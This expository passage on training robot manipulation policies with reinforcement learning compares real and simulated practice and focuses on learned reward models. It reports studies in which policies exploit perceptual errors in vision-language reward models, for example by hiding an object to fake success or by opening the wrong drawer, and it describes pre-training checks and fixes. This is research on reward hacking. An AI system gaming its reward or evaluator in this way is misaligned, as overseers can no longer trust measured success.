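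To make the robot faster than its operators, engineers played its planned movements at a higher speed and let it learn to adjust. The average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when they raised the rate from 60 to 75 steps a second, then recovered with practice. They then repeated this at 90 steps a second. Going straight to 90 reduced performance so much that the policy might not have recovered.

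PPO also needed changes to work with a VLA. It needs the probability of each action, but the policy generates actions by flow matching, which doesn't provide one. Humanoid's software therefore adds random noise at one stage and calculates the probability from that noise. The robot's onboard computer and the training server also gave slightly different probabilities for the same action. This mismatch made learning slower and less stable until the server recalculated the probabilities itself.

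A less obvious problem came from behaviour the reward did not cover. The policy predicts two seconds of movement at a time, and each prediction should begin by repeating a short part of the previous one to keep the movement smooth. PPO rewarded only the actions the robot carried out, so the policy gradually stopped repeating this part accurately. Errors built up from one prediction to the next, and the arm not used in the task began to drift. Adding a supervised loss for the repeated part fixed this.

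Some of what the robot learned carried over to related situations. Practice with bottles raised throughput by 40 per cent for snack cans and 13 per cent for soft bags. In the ring task, Humanoid trained only the picking stage, but the whole task became faster. This result supports training the stage that limits a task, as PARTS did for cable insertion.

Humanoid wants a success rate of 99.9 per cent and believes that more practice will achieve it. The evidence is that learning on the real robot has so far followed the same curve as learning in simulation, where the policy reaches 100 per cent. This is an extrapolation, and the last few failures may have causes that the simulator leaves out. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 fails would also take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or nearly 11 hours of lifting totes at the final speed.

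### Resets, labels and changing conditions

These systems need different amounts of human work once practice has begun.

| System | What judges success | What happens after an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A classifier trained for the task | A script or a person resets the scene |
| RECAP | A person | A person resets the scene |
| Collective Experience Learning | A person | A person resets the scene |
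| FIND | A vision-language model | The robot starts another task, with help after about 7% of attempts |

People still have to label and reset each attempt even when they don't give corrections. In the phone-packing run, each of the 96 robots finished an attempt about every four minutes, so the fleet finished one about every 2.5 seconds. If each attempt took 30 seconds to label and reset, 12 people would have been constantly busy. This work grows in proportion to the number of robots.

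Hardware faults also become routine. During the same run, which lasted from morning to evening, a robot had a fault every 22 minutes on average, and 22 of the 96 robots had at least one. The control software restarted the affected robot while the others continued, so only 1.3 per cent of total robot time was lost to faults. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, even five-minute restarts would have taken up a large part of the day.

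Conditions can change during several days of training, which makes progress hard to measure. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But the engineers had also used a frozen copy of the starting policy for around 10 per cent of attempts, and its reward had risen just as much. The reward had risen because the task had become easier, and training had not improved the policy. Humanoid now measures every gain against a frozen policy running during the same period.

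Robots of the same model also differ. *Learning from Fleet Experience* found that policies trained on corrections from a single robot sometimes did worse on the two test robots than policies trained only to copy demonstrations. A policy's success on the robot it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Should robots practise in the real world or in simulation?

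Simulation avoids most of this work. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) lists the usual arguments for simulation: experiments are easier to reproduce, learning is safer, and nobody has to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

In November 2026, Vedder argued on broader grounds that simulation will win. He thinks robot learning will follow the path of language models, which first imitated text from the web and later practised on problems with checkable answers. Imitation alone left them confidently wrong, because a confident guess often matches more of the correct answer than an expression of doubt. Practice reduced these errors because a model gets a lower final score if it asserts something false and fails to correct it. Most of the computing power used to train language models now goes into such practice.

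Vedder sees the same lack of reliability in robots trained by imitation, and considers it impractical for people to correct a robot on every new task. He proposes building a simulation from a real scene, training a policy there with reinforcement learning, and then transferring it to the real robot. He specifies a traditional simulation rather than a learned model that generates video.

His point about corrections is a strong objection to HIL-SERL, which depends on them throughout training. It is a weaker objection to Collective Experience Learning and FIND, which improved their policies without corrections during practice. Both systems still needed demonstrations, and the fleet also needed earlier corrections.

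The comparison with language models is also limited because a simulated robot practises with only approximate physics, and its policy may exploit the inaccuracies. A language model that practises mathematics faces the same kind of problem in training and in use, and a proof checker can give it an exact result. Lee (2026) notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that a walking policy Figure trained in simulation transferred to a real robot without changes, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

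Humanoid trains on real robots for this reason. The company says grippers, objects and contact are still hard to simulate faithfully for many different workplaces. It also wants robots to keep learning after customers receive them, when every correction by a supervisor could count as a sign of failure. But it develops its training methods in simulation, where experiments are quick and cheap, and hopes to train on simulated and real attempts together.

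Its results partly support both sides. The close match between its simulated and real learning curves suggests that the simulator captures much of what makes the task difficult, but it doesn't show that a policy trained only in the simulator would work on the real robot. None of these works trains the same policy both ways and compares the total resources required.

Human work is likely to matter more than robot time in the choice between real and simulated practice. At four days per task, 100 tasks would take 400 robot-days, which a fleet of 100 robots could complete in less than a week. Real practice needs people to reset scenes and label results, while simulated practice requires them to build each scene and check that its physics is accurate enough. Vision-language models already reduce the labelling, and better reconstruction tools would reduce the work of building scenes.

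For now, simulation is the better choice for walking, because the robot falls many times in training and the simulated physics transfers well to the real world. For folding laundry, making coffee and packing boxes, the best evidence comes from practice on real robots. Vedder's prediction may still prove right for these tasks, but only if simulators reproduce cloth, liquids and tight contact well enough for the policy to work on real robots.

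## Training a policy against a learned reward

Fang and colleagues found no sign that their policies exploited errors in the vision-language model that evaluated them. Other policies have exploited such errors, and some never completed the task. General reward models share this weakness with success classifiers, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even when the score is wrong.

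### Small errors on recordings, large errors after training

Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 recorded attempts at picking up a mug and gets 990 right. In the other ten, the gripper hides the mug from the camera, and the model gives a reward of 1 to what is really a failure. Its average error on the recordings is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\,\big|\hat R(\tau) - R(\tau)\big| = 0.01$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the model's score for attempt $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ is the true reward and $D$ is the set of recordings. A policy that hides the mug every time earns the full predicted reward and never succeeds. The model now misjudges every attempt, although its weights have not changed.

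The *regret* of a policy is the true return it gives up compared with the best policy. If the best policy always picks up the mug, the regret here is 1, the largest possible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, a reward model can have a small error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret. In the mug example, the average error weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the recordings, while regret depends on how often the new policy causes it. Skalse and colleagues had shown that almost any imperfect proxy can be exploitable in principle, and the 2025 result means that a small measured error does not rule this out.

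In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B classified the video so far as 1 (task complete) or 0 (not complete). The predicted reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero.

On clips cut from successful demonstrations, the reward model wrongly accepted only 5.3 per cent of those in which the task was unfinished, an error rate that had not looked alarming. But it accepted only 0.6 per cent of those in which the task was finished. The arm could therefore earn more reward by staying in a position that the model wrongly classified as success than by putting the nut on the peg.

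### Learning from random movements

A policy that starts with random movements has no tendency to do the task properly, so everything it learns comes from the reward. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested reward models this way in *SOLE-R1*, on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. The robots had no demonstrations, success labels or other rewards.

Policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent on seven tasks, and those trained on rewards from Gemini did so on five. Policies trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one family of simulated tasks, although both reward models had improved policies on real robots that already succeeded some of the time.

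GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed mostly because the policies exploited their perceptual errors. For example, a model might register an object as lifted when the gripper was only hiding it, or as held when the gripper was only close to it. Many policies ended training with high predicted progress and almost no true success. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand across all the methods. Imagined success was the main error in 42 per cent of the attempts scored by GPT-5 and 38 per cent of those scored by Gemini 3 Pro.

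The reward model SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step, it receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It generates a short explanation of what has changed, then a progress score from −100 to 100. Negative scores mean the robot has made the situation worse.

Its training data came from about 41,000 videos. In simulation, software inserted random movements at different points in successful demonstrations. In some of the resulting attempts the arm missed or dropped the object, and in others it recovered. The simulator's exact positions then gave a distance for each frame:

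$$y_t = (1-w)\,d_{\text{gripper, object}} + w\,d_{\text{object, goal}}$$

Here $w$ is a weight chosen for each task. Progress was 0 at the largest distance in the attempt and 1 at the smallest. Software then converted this value to the model's scale. Real videos have no exact positions, so software labelled progress by elapsed time and reversed some sections to show lost progress. Schroeder and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce explanations and scores, and then used reinforcement learning to make the scores more accurate.

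Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 of the 40 tasks. The tasks included some on a real Franka arm, each with only one training run of two hours, or about 150 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the success condition at any moment, even if it then dropped the object.

SOLE-R1 wrongly detected success in only 9 per cent of the reviewed attempts. When its policies failed, it was usually because the score stayed low and flat, which gave the robot nothing to learn from. The model often missed brief events, such as a button press. It also tended to give a low score when it could not determine whether the gripper held an object. Scoring uncertain cases low protects against exploitation, but it can withhold reward from a near miss that would have led to a success.

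The reward at each step was the progress score itself, not the change since the last step, so a robot that finds a position with a falsely high score can stay there and keep collecting that score. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, which would largely prevent this, but found the simpler reward sufficient.

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025. Newer ones judge recorded attempts much better, but RRM-Bench-1K did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit them.

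### More successes and more wrong drawers

A policy can also exploit a reward model while getting better at the task. *CriticHack*, published in October 2026 by Luo and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team), showed this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open.

An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Each training run started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts. Robometer scored eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame.

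Before training, 17.2 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 per cent opened the wrong drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with every policy tested on the same 512 scenarios. The rewards in the first and last rows had five training runs each, and the others had three.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
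| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change is well within the margin of error, so the completion signal raised only success, while the learned rewards raised both outcomes. Since the starting policy, task and algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

Robometer's published recipe rewards predicted progress at each step and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have ended 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of the successes.

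Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They tested the starting policy and three policies for each reward, with 120 trials per group.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

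The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points. These trials show that a fault learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, but they do not show a real arm learning the fault through its own practice. It seems likely that a real arm would learn it, because Robometer made the same error on the real videos. It gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all attempts.

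### Why the standard checks passed

Engineers commonly check whether a reward model separates successes from failures and whether task success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task. Before training, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time.

This figure hides the wrong-drawer failures because they made up only 72 of the 424 failures. Write $A_{S,W}$ for the share of pairs in which a success outscores a wrong-drawer failure, and $A_{S,N}$ for the same share against all other failures. The overall figure is the weighted average

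$$A = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)A_{S,N} \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. In most of the other failures the arm made little progress, so they were easy to recognise. Against wrong-drawer failures, Robometer was barely better than guessing.

Success rose because training turned some of these easy failures into successes, but it also turned others into wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues traced this in a second study, which began with a different policy and drawer layout. Over five training runs, 302 attempts changed from other kinds of failure to successes, and another 189 changed to wrong-drawer failures.

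To find the cause, they rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's average score fell below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, scores rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 for those that had opened the top drawer. Robometer could therefore recognize a drawer task, but it did not use the instruction to identify the correct drawer.

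A broad benchmark might not have revealed this weakness. Robometer did well on the failures in RRM-Bench-1K that resembled successes, but those came from various tasks, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on one cabinet with three similar drawers.

### Which outcomes become more common

CriticHack explains the result with the KL-penalised optimum, applied to whole attempts instead of single actions. Training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each attempt by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new share of an outcome $c$, such as wrong-drawer failures, is

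$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its share under the starting policy and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over that policy's attempts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the average score for the outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if successes score higher.

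On the drawer task, successes had an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, so the remaining 68.7 per cent of attempts must have averaged about 0.18. Suppose that every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $e^{1.28} = 3.60$, $e^{1.22} = 3.39$ and $e^{0.36} = 1.43$. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives

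$$0.172 \times 3.60 = 0.62, \qquad 0.141 \times 3.39 = 0.48, \qquad 0.687 \times 1.43 = 0.98$$

These add up to 2.08, and dividing each by the total gives about 30, 23 and 47 per cent. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, and the other outcomes become less common. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger training.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
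|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Once the other failures have almost gone, the balance between successes and wrong-drawer failures depends on the successes' small lead of 0.03 in score. It would be unwise to rely on this lead, because in the second drawer study wrong-drawer failures scored 0.70 and successes only 0.63. With these scores, the same calculation at $\beta = 0.01$ leaves more than 99 per cent of attempts opening the wrong drawer. Average scores also become a poor guide under such strong training, because the few highest-scoring attempts dominate.

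Luo and colleagues observed this second pattern when they restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that each led to different movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, so a check on task success would have revealed the problem.

For the first drawer study, they also applied the formula to each attempt's own score, with $\beta$ set to match the measured rise in reward. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. The formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, but training also creates new ones, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

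### Predictions made before training

A stacking task was a stronger test of the rule. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Half of the policy's demonstrations stacked the decoy, and the policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or a decoy of nearly the same red.

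Here, stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target, so the relevant comparison is between those two outcomes, not between the decoy and the average of all attempts. Luo and colleagues committed to a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it. The scores in the table are averages for the starting policy, and the last column combines three training runs.

| Arrangement | Target stacks | Decoy stacks | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before and after |
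|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% to 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The first two arrangements differ only in which cube is in which place, yet training against the same reward model ruined one policy and raised the other's success rate to 88 per cent. Training on the simulator's signal for a correct stack removed the decoy stacks in every arrangement.

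In the third arrangement, Robometer scored near-red decoy stacks above target stacks but gave blue ones only 0.17. If we had considered each colour separately, we would have predicted more mistakes with the near-red decoy. But the policy chose one position for both decoys, and the target's position scored higher on average.

In the second and third arrangements, decoy stacks scored well above the averages for all attempts (0.34 and 0.30), so the rule used for the drawers would have raised two false alarms. To choose the right comparison, an engineer needs to know which behaviours the policy can substitute for each other, and this may be hard to establish for a large VLA with many skills.

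### Checking a reward before training

CriticHack turns the rule into a test that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenarios.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

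The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person could supply them by watching a few hundred videos of a real robot. The test was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and in seven of them they had the result before training.

All nine studies used two tasks and one kind of mistake, which somebody had to define in advance. The test also cannot evaluate behaviour that the starting policy never shows. It would have helped Schroeder and colleagues little, because their policies began with random movements and only later learned behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

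### Putting the other objects back

If the test rejects a reward, the engineer has to change that reward. In a simulator, CriticHack's repair removes the score a robot earns by moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each attempt, software restores the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames and returns the unmentioned objects to their starting positions, leaving the arm and the objects in the instruction where they were in that frame. It then renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer.

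In a repaired video of a wrong-drawer failure, the arm pulls back and the upper drawer does not move. The average score for these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, similar to the results of training on the simulator's completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after training on the original reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the repair eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

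Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

Re-rendering requires a simulator during training, though the finished policy can run on a real robot. It needs no outcome labels, but software must identify which objects the instruction refers to. It would not prevent every exploit. For example, if an arm covers the correct object and only appears to hold it, the arm will still appear to hold it after the other objects are put back.

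### Using outcome labels

Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labeled as successes or failures, of which 91 had succeeded. Using it as the only reward in the second drawer study raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-drawer failures essentially unchanged. With Robometer as the reward, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points.

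Multiplying the task-specific classifier's output by the score from Robometer, a general reward model, worked no better than using the classifier alone. A simulator provided the labels in this experiment, but people could label a few hundred attempts for a real task. Some of the labelled attempts came from policies already trained against earlier rewards, so the classifier's examples probably included the kinds of mistakes that policy training encourages. VICE gets a similar benefit by adding the current policy's attempts to its negative examples.

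Gumbsch and colleagues use a small number of labels to rewrite the instruction instead of training a classifier. Their method, Demo2Reward, takes three to ten successful demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task was complete. One vision-language model receives examples of another's mistakes and proposes a clearer instruction. Software keeps the new wording if it improves

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

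where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight means that avoiding false successes takes priority.

For placing a can, the rewritten instruction reduced false acceptances from 26.1 per cent to zero on these clips, but it also reduced correct acceptances from 100 to 68.8 per cent. For the nut, false acceptances fell from 5.3 per cent to zero, and correct acceptances rose from 0.6 to 14.9 per cent. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they probably overstate accuracy on new attempts.

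The method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a policy trained on a hand-made success test.

An instruction can fit a few demonstrations without describing the task accurately. One rewritten instruction for closing a box required the box to be visibly off the table, although the task was only to put on its cover. Another described a blue stick as red. Such wording may match how the model interprets those videos, but a change in camera angle or lighting could make it useless. Because the demonstrations all end in success, they also contain few of the mistakes a learning policy makes.

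### Training on difficult failures

A reward model can learn from examples of mistakes before it is used to train a policy. For wrong-drawer failures, the most useful examples would show the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding these *hard negatives* to the training data but did not test the idea.

The best evidence comes from Schroeder and colleagues, who trained a version of SOLE-R1 without the simulated attempts that contained random mistakes but kept the videos with reversed sections. Policies exploited this version much more often, for example by hovering near an object or lining up with it. The reversed videos had taught the model that progress can fall, but not that a gripper can be near a handle without having moved it. Tian and colleagues similarly object that altered recordings of success cannot reproduce the failures that arise as a policy reacts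 to its own earlier mistakes.

Such failures can be collected easily and safely in a simulator, as SOLE-R1's were. Hard negatives can also come from real robots, but someone must record the failures and often label them. Solving the drawer problem seems to require new training data, because changing how Robometer's scores are used did not solve it. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the requested instruction, but the difference ranked a wrong-drawer failure above a success in 81 per cent of pairs.

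### Changing the policy less

Engineers can also stop training earlier or use a stronger KL penalty, neither of which requires a simulator. In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues tested the policies after every ten rounds of training. The KL distance column shows how far the policy had moved from its starting point at each decision, and the other columns show changes in percentage points.

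| Rounds | KL distance | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Both outcomes grew at every checkpoint, so the policy had no early period of learning only the task. Stopping after ten rounds would have avoided most of the extra wrong-drawer failures, but would also have lost most of the improvement. A smaller policy change only slows the growth, because the reward still favours both outcomes. The slower growth can give engineers time to notice a problem, provided they measure wrong-object failures separately from overall success.
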